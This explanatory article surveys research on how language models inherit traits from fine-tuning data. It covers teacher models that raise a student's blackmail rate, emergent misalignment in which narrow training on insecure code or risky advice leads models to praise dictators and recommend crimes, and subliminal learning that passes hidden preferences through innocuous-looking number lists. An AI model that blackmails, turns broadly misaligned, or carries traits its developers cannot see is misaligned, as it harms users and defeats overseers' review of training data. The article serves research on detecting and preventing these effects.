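A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the date prompts contribute +4 to the log-odds of date confusion with Gemini's answers and −4 with Olmo's, and all the other prompts together contribute +2 and −2 respectively. With Gemini's answers throughout, the log-odds add up to 6, and the rate of date confusion is 99.8%. Deleting the date prompts lowers the log-odds to 2 and the rate to 88%. Keeping the date prompts but giving them Olmo's answers lowers the log-odds to −2 and the rate to 12%.

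On this account, deleting the examples leaves the model to generalise from the rest of Gemini's answers, while replacing them shows it what to do instead. The team could not tell whether the model infers a whole character from the remaining answers or just learns from milder examples that the filter missed.

Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all involving refusals, was enough to raise the blackmail rate. The blackmail results need some caution, though, because Olmo hardly ever identified the opportunity for blackmail, so some of its apparent good behaviour may come from lack of ability.

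Another group of researchers tried deleting examples from Olmo 3's SFT data. They trained a quick version of the 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 of the examples and chose several habits that became more common, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of an issue, using bold text and refusing harmful requests. They scored every example for its likely contribution to each habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

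Their methods did work when the bad data was narrow. In a separate test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other subjects too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked as most responsible:

| How the examples to remove were chosen | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 18.7% |
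| At random | 13.9% |
| Estimated influence on the model's parameters | 12.2% |
| Change in the model's internal state | 6.1% |
| A classifier trained on internal states | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 0.0% |

The failure on ordinary habits therefore probably reflects how those habits arise. When the researchers trained the model only on coding problems, or only on scientific reasoning, many of the same habits appeared. Olmo 3 had already seen a lot of assistant-like text before SFT, and almost any further examples may bring out an assistant character with these habits. But the quick version behaved like an assistant only about half as often as the published model, so the result may not hold for full training.

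When the researchers removed the bold markers from training examples, the model used bold text as often as before. But a reader who repeated the test with Claude's help found that removing the markers does reduce bold text if one edits the right examples, and not only the coding ones.

The reader also disputed the starting point for bold text. The study reported that SFT raised its use from 29% of answers to 96%, but in the reader's quick check, which may have used different questions, the model already used it in 69% of answers before SFT. This doesn't affect the results for the other habits.

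### When the lesson differs from the text

The financial advice in that test is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

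When Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. What the model learned depended on what the examples implied about the person writing them, so a reviewer who read only the code would have wrongly expected both datasets to teach the same thing.

One main explanation is that the data is evidence of a malicious or reckless author, and training on it leads the model to adopt that character everywhere. The other is that training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also affect other behaviour.

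Nadaf identified a small set of directions in the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that represent the speaker's character. He found them by comparing the model's internal state on identical answers that followed two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

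This supports the idea that the model already represents a reckless character and that bad data brings it out. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have interfered with learning more generally. Models trained on insecure code also gave answers no worse than those of models trained on the educational version. The difference between the two datasets appeared only in a more sensitive measure at the first step of training.

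*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause as an open question and reports that the measured rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Prediction may be possible without a full explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal state on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

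In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from training text that contains no visible trace of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete any answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

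The student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested preferences for 30 colours.

A person could read all of those numbers without finding anything wrong. However, Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained small adapters, was strongest at a moderate adapter size, and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

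These tests used open models. Earlier researchers reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning them through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies.

A third mismatch is called negation neglect, after a 2026 paper. A model trained on text that labels a claim as false may learn the claim without learning that it is false. A demonstration that repeats a myth to reject it could therefore reinforce the myth in the model.

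Writing reasons into the demonstrations makes the intended lesson clearer to a reader, but the trading-charter experiments showed that the model may not act on those reasons.

### Demonstrations from a trained teacher

These results matter most when the demonstrations were written by a model trained with RLHF. The student model can pick up preferences that came from the comparisons used to train that model, which the student's developer may never have seen. Deleting the answers that show those preferences most clearly may not prevent this.

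Subliminal learning is probably not the usual route. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a shared base model as a condition for it. Google DeepMind counts its own results as evidence against this explanation because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters. But a shared base model may not be strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as they do in ordinary SFT data.

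A developer who uses an earlier version of an assistant to write training data for the next one has more reason to worry about passing on traits that aren't visible in the text, since the two may share a base model. Anthropic did something similar when it trained other Claude models on advice that Claude had written. If Nief and colleagues are right, training all the parameters instead of an adapter would remove much of that risk, but the new model could still learn traits that are visible in the text.

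Testing the teacher may reveal more than reading its answers. In Google DeepMind's experiments, students whose teachers scored higher on date confusion or blackmail tended to score higher too. But students were less prone to date confusion than their teachers and more prone to blackmail, so a student could fail a blackmail test that its teacher passed.

Inheritance can also be useful. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to give one model a good trait, later models can acquire it by copying that model's answers. When a bad trait turns up, the developer can have a different teacher answer the relevant prompts again, which worked far better for Gemini than deleting them. This requires a record of which model wrote each demonstration. The new teacher will have traits of its own, so the developer needs to test the student again.
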